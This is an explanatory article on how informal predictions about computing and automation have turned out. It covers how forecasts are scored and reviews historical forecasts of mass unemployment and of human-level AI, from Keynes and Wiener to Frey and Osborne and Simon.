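# How Informal Predictions About Computing and Automation Have Turned Out

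## What counts as an essayistic prediction and how it is scored

An essayistic prediction is a claim about the future argued in an essay, column, popular book, interview or blog post, without a formal survey, a scoring rule or a published model behind it. Since the 1930s economists, engineers, journalists and novelists have predicted, mostly in this form, what computers and automation would do to work, commerce and the human mind. Few people go back to check such claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes past predictions of AI's arrival as largely informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. Anyone who wants to know how good these predictions were has to build the record afterwards from writing that was not meant to be graded.

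### Who speaks, and in what form

Who makes a prediction is a separate question from how they make it. The speaker may be a layperson, an expert or a pundit, meaning a public commentator who makes predictions outside any scoring system. Some pundits are experts in the field and some are not. The prediction may be in prose or a probability that somebody later scores.

An expert's predictions in a blog post still count as essayistic. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, posted a long list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He complained that people who make wild predictions about AI, himself included, bear "no responsibility for being right or wrong". Unlike most columnists, he attached dates so that readers could hold him to account. But he gave no probabilities, and he scores the predictions himself.

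A superforecaster is a person selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past scored tournaments, and may know little about computing. Forecasting platforms, such as Metaculus, are websites that collect, combine and score many people's probabilities on defined questions. Expert surveys ask researchers in a field for dates or probabilities. They fall between essayistic predictions and scored forecasts because the answers are numbers, but often nobody can score them for decades.

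Conclusions about which speakers predict well are shaky, as one well-known finding shows. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Ten years later Sarma and colleagues were still repeating the original claim. With the error removed, the finding does not support the idea that expertise makes no difference, but the correction leaves open how much difference it makes.

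### From a sentence to a question

Scoring a prediction requires a dated event, criteria for deciding whether it happened, and a probability. Applying those criteria to decide whether the event happened is called resolution. Some old forecasts nearly meet these requirements. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check (the level was about 370). It also cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else.

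A columnist might write, "Computers will soon put translators out of work." Scorers must make several decisions to turn that sentence into a prediction that a stranger could judge true or false.

1. "Translators" needs a population. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes counts of employed interpreters and translators from two surveys. The survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, and a great many translators freelance, so the household survey is the better choice.
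2. "Out of work" needs a number. Presumably the columnist doesn't mean every last one. A fall by half seems a fair reading, though somebody else might say a third.
3. "Soon" needs a date. Say 2031.
4. "Computers will put" is a claim about causes. A recession could also halve the count, and no table of employment figures gives the reason for a change. The simplest course is to drop the cause and ask only about the count.
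5. The source may fail. If the Bureau merges the category with another or stops publishing it, the question is void.

The resulting question is whether the Bureau's household survey will show an annual average number of employed interpreters and translators for 2031 that is at or below half its 2026 figure. The claim can be scored once it has a probability, perhaps 30%.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proto-question" for an unfinished forecasting question whose general meaning is clear but which nobody could resolve objectively. The paper's automated system wrote 14,073 proto-questions from news articles and company forecasts, refined them all, and kept 1,499 after strict filtering and removing duplicates.

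The finished question is narrower than the sentence it came from, and the columnist could fairly object that a collapse in translators' pay would also have borne out the original. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest replacing a vague question with several that pass a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" struggles with that test, so the guidelines replace it with questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the federal debt.

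Even careful people can leave the terms of a prediction unclear. In 2016 two writers bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and it doesn't score a question if the outcome is too unclear or an assumption behind the question fails. Roughly 8% of its questions go unscored for these reasons, according to the figure Bosse and colleagues use.

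Nobody agrees beforehand on the criteria for scoring an essay's predictions. The grader sets them later, already knowing the outcome, and hindsight influences the choice. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. A reader who grew up with the internet will naturally take this to mean the internet. Whether the date was right depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users, and each reading gives a different decade.

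### The Brier score and calibration

Once a question has both a probability and an answer, the scoring is simple. The usual rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted to grade rain forecasts in a way that gave forecasters no reason to shade them. Take the stated probability $f$, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average over all $N$ questions:

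$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that fails to happen: the cost is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Had it happened, the cost would have been 0.01. A forecast of 50% costs 0.25 either way. A columnist's flat "will", if a grader reads it as 100%, costs either nothing or the full 1. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the errors for rain and for no rain together, so his own scores run from 0 to 2. Later work such as *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses the formula above.)

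The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes an event has probability $p$ but announces $q$, the score they should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Someone who believes 70% and announces 100% should expect 0.30 instead of 0.21. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified certainties "is fooling nobody but himself".

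A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster clearly had some skill. Essays seldom allow such a comparison. If half of a writer's predictions came true, that may be impressive or dismal, depending on how hard they were and how sure the writer was. Muehlhauser found that old forecasts rarely come with either a baseline or a stated confidence.

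Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Brier also checked this on a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Good calibration alone takes little skill, since anyone can call coin flips at 50% and be perfectly calibrated. The forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. This second skill is called "resolution", as in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), though the same word is also used for deciding how a question came out.

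Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one requires many questions. If the true chance is 70%, the formula gives the better forecaster an average advantage of 0.01 per question, but that advantage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before the average advantage is twice its standard error. A dozen checkable claims from an essayist are therefore far too few for fine comparisons, though plenty to reveal gross error.

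### "By" and "no earlier than"

Brooks dated his predictions in three ways. "BY 2030" means the event will happen by then. "NET 2030", for "no earlier than", means it won't happen before then. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, which makes it a NET claim with a fixed date. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks marks a BY claim correct if the event happened in time and a NET claim correct if it did not happen before the given date.

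BY and NET claims carry different risks, because a NET claim doesn't commit its author to the event ever happening. Brooks gave NET 2036 for a flying car that any American with enough money could buy, and added that it might not happen by 2050. Most new things that people ask about don't arrive on schedule. Bosse and colleagues put the share of yes/no questions on Metaculus that resolve yes at about 30%, so someone who answered every one with "not by then" would be right about 70% of the time without any insight. Question writers choose their subjects differently from essayists, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a high hit rate on NET claims deserves less credit than the same rate on BY claims.

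A BY claim fails when its date is too early and a NET claim when its date is too late, so a writer who makes only NET claims can never be shown to have expected too much of technology.

Before 2030, a BY 2030 claim can only be proved right, while a NET 2030 claim can only be proved wrong. Counting only the settled cases before then will therefore make enthusiasts look more accurate than they are and doubters look less accurate.

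### What distorts a track record

Collections of famous bad predictions are nearly useless as evidence, because the compiler chose only failures and didn't count the other predictions people made. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting use selected examples in this way, with believers listing successes and doubters listing failures. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a related point about people who dismissed aircraft, telephones and personal computers as toys. The same dismissal would have been right for the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew for 21 seconds and burned nearly a litre of fuel per second.

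Published predictions are already a selected sample before anyone compiles them into a list. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect that people with early dates for human-level AI are more likely to publicise them, and very roughly estimates the resulting gap between public statements and surveys at less than a decade. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, also from AI Impacts, argues that people who enter a field tend to be those who expect the most from it, and estimates that this makes predicted dates decades earlier. Both estimates rest on comparisons between groups of forecasters, so they can't show which group was closer to the truth, and the people with earlier dates may turn out to be right.

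The best defence is to choose the people before looking at how they did. The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and commissioned a firm called Arb Research to grade predictions from their nonfiction. Karnofsky judged the results fine on the whole, while Luu found that every futurist from the list had a poor record. The two assessments covered different people and used different rules, so both may be right about their own samples, but a reader who saw only one would get a very one-sided view.

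Authors are poor judges of their own predictions. Luu noticed that the weaker predictors seldom examined their errors and instead promoted their next predictions by citing a few earlier claims that had come true, or sounded as though they had. Independent grading helps somewhat. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's three-step scale, and it gave the same mark as the original grader in seven of ten matched cases. Claimed hit rates for the inventor Ray Kurzweil range from 7% to 86%.

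Some predictions change what happens. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growth of computing power, became a schedule that chip firms worked to keep. Warnings can instead prevent what they predict. If owners repair their computer systems because a column warned of failures, the failures never come and the column looks like a false alarm. This makes warnings hard to grade, and it also gives writers a convenient excuse when they are wrong. A writer who claims that a warning prevented a failure should be able to show that somebody acted on it and that the failure would otherwise have happened.

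### Kinds of argument

Predictions also differ in the reasoning behind them. A handful of patterns recur in writing about computers, often several in one essay.

- A threshold argument claims that once some quantity passes a certain level, a large change follows quickly. An example is the expectation that machines will match human intelligence soon after computers match the processing power of the brain.
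- A feedback-loop argument claims that a process speeds up, or ruins, itself because its output feeds back into it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems that are good at programming and research to produce the next generation of systems.
- An inevitability argument claims that an outcome must come whatever people choose, usually without a stated date or probability. One might write that automation will reach every office in the end, whatever workers and governments decide.
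- An impossibility argument claims that machines or networks cannot do a thing, in principle or with the current method. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models which build text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world.
- Trend extrapolation continues a measured series at its past rate. The evaluation group METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and forecasters have extended that line to week-long projects by the late 2020s.

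An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in machine ability once machines can improve machines. It is the most dramatic outcome that writers have predicted from this feedback loop.

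## Mass unemployment from automation, forecast from 1930 to 2013

Writers have predicted since the Depression that machines would put large numbers of people out of work for good. These forecasts are easier to check than most predictions made in essays, because the US government regularly publishes counts of who has a job, who is looking for one and how long people work. The mass unemployment these writers predicted had not arrived on any date they gave, and US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Some of their lesser claims did come true.

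### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes thought unemployment caused by technology would pass, though people often cite him as an early prophet of mass unemployment. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he attributed "technological unemployment" to finding ways to save labour faster than finding new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He forecast that by 2030 living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, which takes growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With their basic needs met, people would choose to work less and share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

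Keynes's income forecast has been very accurate. US output per head has risen roughly seven- or eightfold since 1930, despite the major wars and large population growth that Keynes had assumed would not happen.

The forecast for working hours failed. According to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, the average American worker's year fell from 2,440 hours in 1930 to 1,999 in 1964, or from about 47 to 38 hours a week. In November 2026 the average on private payrolls was 34.4 hours a week, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reprints official figures. That figure counts paid hours per job, so the comparison is loose. Even if hours had kept falling at their 1930–64 pace, the average would be about 26 a week in 2030. A column at Project Syndicate notes that hours in developed countries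 have barely changed since the early 1980s.

Part of the reason is an assumption in the essay. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be better off than the neighbours, which he admitted might be insatiable. He assumed that the first kind would determine how much people worked. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts more weight on inequality. He argues that output per hour rose about as Keynes expected, but most families' incomes rose more slowly, so they had less reason to cut their hours.

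### Wiener's factory without employees

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), made a much darker forecast in a letter of 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. The letter, reproduced as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, describes a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, works out what to do, and turns the shafts that drive the machinery, while sensors report the shafts' positions back to it. Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment might come within two if a war forced industry to replace drafted workers.

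Time's *Come the Revolution* reported the public version of the warning, that a third world war would fill factories with machines that cost less than people and would keep the jobs after the war. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote that the coming unemployment would make even the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

The Korean War began within a year, and by 1953 US unemployment was down to 2.9%. The war is a weak test of the two-year forecast because it drew far fewer men out of the factories than a world war would have. The longer forecast covered 1959 to 1969. Over that period, annual average unemployment peaked at 6.7% in 1961 and was 3.5% in 1969.

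The machinery did arrive, with General Motors putting the first industrial robot to work in 1961. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* credits Wiener with foreseeing that automation would put factory workers out of work, as it did to more than a million in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Wiener's mistake was to extend that forecast to the whole labour force. He gave no reason why the displaced workers would not find other work, except to remark that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept its conditions.

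### The Triple Revolution and the commission

By 1964 unemployment had stayed above 5% for more than six years, and many people blamed computers. On 22 March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, academics and writers that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum mainly about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

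The memorandum supplied the economic mechanism that Wiener had left out. Most people can buy things only because they have jobs. When machines displace them, they fall back on minimal government payments and stop buying, so firms cut output and more workers lose their jobs, creating a feedback loop. The committee proposed breaking the link between jobs and income by guaranteeing everyone an adequate income as a right.

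Several of its claims were specific enough to check. It said that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 "through its own efforts", and that there would be no significant private job creation in the coming years if cybernation spread through the services. It also said that productivity growth, already above 3.5% a year, would accelerate, and that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially.

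All three predictions failed within about a decade. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The unemployment rate for Black and other non-white workers fell from nearly 10% to 6.4% over the same years, though it remained about twice the white rate. Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973.

The commission whose figures on hours appear above gave the official answer. Congress created it in August 1964, and its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed high unemployment on weak demand.

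The argument is mostly arithmetic. Total output equals the number of people at work, times the hours each works, times output per hour. For unemployment to hold steady, output therefore has to grow at roughly

$$g_{\text{output}} = g_{\text{output per hour}} + g_{\text{labour force}} - d_{\text{hours}},$$

where $d_{\text{hours}}$ is the yearly percentage fall in hours per worker. For the late 1960s the commission expected 2.8% for productivity, 1.9% for the labour force and a fall in hours of perhaps 0.4%, so output would have to grow by a little over 4% a year. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4%. Another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising.

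The committee also blamed weak demand, so arithmetic alone can't rule out its account. What happened when demand rose is better evidence. Unemployment fell after the tax cut of early 1964 and was down to 3.8% by the time the report came out in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The least educated gained most. During 1965 the rate for people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates fell from 1.5% to 1.4%. If machines had surpassed the abilities of uneducated workers, as the memorandum argued, employers should not have hired those workers when demand rose. The test is imperfect because spending on the Vietnam War was rising by then, and the memorandum had warned that military budgets were sustaining employment. But the source of the demand doesn't matter to this argument, because employers still hired people whom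 machines had supposedly made useless.

The commission's own forecast for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment and projected 75.9 million wage and salary jobs outside farming. There were about 77 million such jobs, but unemployment averaged 8.5%, the worst since the Second World War, because of a deep recession and because more people had come looking for work than anyone had planned for. The commission had written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology. It was right about technology but far too confident that governments could manage demand. High inflation and the 1973 oil shock left them much less room to do so than they had in 1964.

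### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's workerless world

In 1983, with unemployment near 10%, the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the horse's role in farming, and he thought the human role in production was bound to diminish in the same way. The United States had some 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Leontief gave no date, so no employment figure can refute his claim. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and the economist Faye Duchin modelled the US economy industry by industry and projected a much milder effect, with intensive automation over about twenty years saving roughly 10% of the labour needed for the same output.

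Leontief's analogy leaves out a difference between horses and people. Farm horses mostly pulled things, and once machines did that more cheaply, the horses had no other work to move to. People move to work that machines do badly, but this protects them only as long as such work exists and pays enough to live on. The analogy therefore becomes stronger as machines become able to do more kinds of work.

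The activist and writer Jeremy Rifkin brought this forecast to a mass audience in *The End of Work* (1995). Displaced farmhands had earlier moved into factories, and factory workers into services. Rifkin argued that computers were now cutting jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at once, and that the new knowledge industries would employ only a small elite. Rifkin counted more than 90 million of 124 million American jobs as potentially vulnerable to machines. Within five years unemployment had fallen to 4%. Factory employment did shrink, from about 17 million to under 13 million today, but private jobs in education and health roughly doubled.

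The labour market figures for the year of each text come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The last line uses figures from Money Tracker Daily, and the number employed is calculated from them.

| Year | Text | Unemployment | People employed | Share of people 16 and over in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Wiener's letter | 5.9% | 58 million | 55.4% |
| 1964 | Triple Revolution | 5.2% | 69 million | 55.7% |
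| 1983 | Leontief's horses | 9.6% | 101 million | 57.9% |
| 1995 | *The End of Work* | 5.6% | 125 million | 62.9% |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | 7.4% | 144 million | 58.6% |
| November 2026 | | 4.0% | about 164 million | 59.3% |

The share of people in work peaked at 64.4% in 2000 and has never returned to that level. A defender of Rifkin could cite this, although an ageing population accounts for much of the fall. These texts appeared during slumps or while employment was still recovering from one. Keynes warned in 1930 that the depression was blinding people to the longer trend.

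### Where the 47% came from

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, produced a formal estimate with a published method. Other people turned it into a prediction.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes the skills each job requires. At a workshop in Oxford, a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers labelled the 70 occupations they felt sure about, marking 37 as automatable and the rest as not. Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET ratings that reflect three things computers did badly: handling objects in awkward spaces, creative work, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical classifier on the ratings and labels for the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated.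 They counted occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of American jobs.

The 47% includes every job in an occupation scored at 0.71 and none in an occupation scored at 0.69, so it is not an estimate of the share of jobs that would disappear. Each score is the probability that computer-controlled equipment could do the work, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, and their model left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. In newspapers and speeches, the figure became a forecast that robots would take half of all jobs within twenty years.

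Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, examined the weakest part of the method, the 70 workshop labels. The classifier reproduced these labels well, and 94% of the occupations it called at risk had that label. But this shows only that it agreed with the workshop participants, since nobody has a list of occupations truly at risk. Walsh, an AI researcher, gave the same 70 occupations to three larger groups in early 2017 and asked which were at risk in the next two decades. He also asked when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

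| Group | People | Mean number at risk, of 70 | Median number | Median date for a 50% chance of such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 2039 |

The two groups of experts did not differ significantly, but the non-experts named clearly more occupations than either. Their median of 37 matches the workshop's count exactly, though not necessarily the same 37 occupations. That match is less impressive than it looks. The non-experts were readers of an article on the website The Conversation, which described a program's victory over leading poker players, introduced Frey and Osborne's report and then invited them to take part. (The site sent 548 responses, of which the results count 473.)

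It is too early to score the answers on occupations, which run to 2037 and have no criterion for "at risk". So far, the slow pace of job loss is consistent with the experts' caution. But AI has advanced much faster since 2022 than most researchers expected, and the non-experts' date of 2039 for machine ability now looks like a better guess than the experts' later dates.

Occupational counts since 2013 give some support to Frey and Osborne's ranking but very little to the popular version. Telemarketers, given a 0.99 probability of automation, fell in number by more than half in the decade to 2023. But cashiers (0.97) held steady at about 3.3 million, and accountants and auditors (0.94) rose from about 1.2 million to 1.4 million. A count across all occupations is better evidence than selected examples. In *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, a study for the OECD, Georgieff and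 Milanez (2021) compared 21 countries between 2012 and 2019 using a risk measure derived from Frey and Osborne's. Employment grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones.

### From the task to the job

The gloomier forecasts move too quickly from a machine being able to do some work to the people who do that work losing their jobs. Several things have to happen in between. Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, but he still expected full employment.

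To replace a worker, a machine has to be cheaper than the worker, counting installation and the cost of its mistakes. The Triple Revolution memorandum claimed that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the worker's annual wage. But a low purchase price doesn't help if the machine does only part of the job. Radiologists and lorry drivers, two favourite examples, both do a good deal besides reading scans and steering. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable. Frey and Osborne had estimated the same kind of technical possibility, but their result differed, mostly because they treated everybody with the same job title as doing the same work.

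The effect of automation on jobs also depends on demand. If a machine doubles output per hour, a firm needs half the labour only if it sells no more than before. The commission's figures show both outcomes. American farm productivity rose by 5.7% a year after the war, but farm output rose by only 1.4% a year because people can eat only so much. The number of farmers and farm workers therefore fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. In the private economy as a whole, output per hour rose by 81% between 1947 and 1965, yet total employment rose by 22% because people spent their higher incomes on other goods and services, which created jobs.

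This doesn't guarantee a good result for displaced workers. Many of the farm workers exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto, in the commission's words. It doesn't guarantee new work in future either. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when AI automates tasks, workers may take on more valuable ones, lower costs may bring in new demand, or employers may keep the savings. No general economic rule predicts which will happen. A firm can also reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

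### The missing white-collar jobs of 2025 and 2026

The newest evidence for the old forecast is a shortfall in white-collar hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published a report with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth path implied. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report about 31.9 million jobs, compared with an expected 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

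The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline, because no one can observe how many white-collar jobs there would have been without AI. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, extended the 2015–19 trend and found a shortfall about twice as large. Those were all years of expansion, whereas the longer baseline includes the 2008 crash.

The cause is even less certain. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap. The timing supports this, since employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, too late to have caused the turn. But output in those sectors kept growing while employment fell 1.9%. A slump in demand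 alone would have reduced output too, so something raised productivity, which could have been AI or simply the cutting of surplus staff.

Entry-level hiring fits the AI explanation somewhat better. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings meant for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. Graduate unemployment is weaker evidence than it seems. Bloomberg's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025) reported that degree-holders made up a record share of the unemployed, but that share tends to rise as more of the workforce has degrees. The unemployment rate among degree-holders was 2.8%, up half a percentage point in a year.

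Other figures are evidence against mass displacement. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) found that openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, with layoffs near historic lows. A one-month rise can easily reverse. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. The survey can't settle whether AI has reduced hiring, because a graduate who never got an interview would not know if AI was the reason.

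Employers have expected AI to reduce their workforces more often than it has. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the later one, 14% said it had.

New forecasts are still appearing. In September 2026, Anthropic set out three levels of disruption for the US job market. In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, Jassem (2026) wrote that losses on that scale could come within four years. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), projected the same month that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers might have to change occupation. That estimate ranges from 6 to 16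 million, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology and how demand for labour responds.

Even if AI caused the whole 1.5 million shortfall, it would amount to less than 1% of the US labour force. The effect may also not show up in the unemployment rate, because people who are never hired can stay in education, take worse jobs or give up looking. The rate fell in November 2026 partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in a month, and Rainey puts the labour force's decline over the year at one million. The Triple Revolution memorandum also complained of hidden joblessness in 1964. The boom that followed drew people back into the labour market, which suggested that they had lacked job offers rather than ability. There has been no strong hiring boom since the AI tools spread, so there has not yet been a comparable test for white-collar workers.

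## Human-level machines and the intelligence explosion, forecast from 1957 to 2012

Forecasts of mass unemployment rested on beliefs about what machines would soon be able to do. From 1957 onwards, some of the people who wrote the first AI programs made dated forecasts about the machines themselves. Almost all the deadlines that have passed were missed. Several of the predicted abilities did arrive later, so the delays can be measured.

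### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written it with Allen Newell, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations researchers used computers for problems they could state in numbers and solve by a known method, such as scheduling a factory. Simon pointed out that most executive decisions are not like this. Somebody drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers". He and Newell thought computers could handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a solution.

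Simon had little evidence, and he warned his audience that examples were "still very few". He, Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved theorems in logic. Other people's programs could tell an O from an A, design small electric motors and play a fair game of draughts. Simon based four predictions for the next ten years on these cases and the pace of research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them in long extracts.

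1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A grader who finds that too minor would put the date later still.
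3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A machine at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the results were interesting. Nobody can grade this one without first deciding which critics count.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. Psychologists did come to treat the mind as a processor of information, but most of them went on stating their theories in prose.

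None of the four predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. Simon also expected that machines would, "in a visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but this prediction is too vague to score.

The chess prediction came true late, and the machine's win didn't show what the forecasters had hoped it would. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess.

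Their optimism was understandable at the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name. The organisers hoped that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language and self-improvement. Computers already did calculations that only highly trained people could manage, so it seemed reasonable to suppose that they could soon do what any child does, such as understand a sentence or recognise a face. These tasks turned out to be far harder to program than the calculations. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because the organisers had first-hand experience of building computers and programming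 languages.

### Any work a man can do

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the sentence in a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980. Machines did not have this capability by either date.

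The sentence comes from a passage about employment, in which Simon explained why people would still have jobs. He relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each producer should do the work at which it is relatively best. If a machine can write ten reports or make two repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one repair, the machine is better at both. But in the time the machine takes to make one repair, it could write five reports, while the person could write only one in the time they take to make a repair. A firm with a limited number of machines will therefore use them to write reports and have the person make repairs.

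Simon expected people to keep work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with services that depend on meeting customers face to face and some kinds of unstructured problem solving. He thought they would do less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

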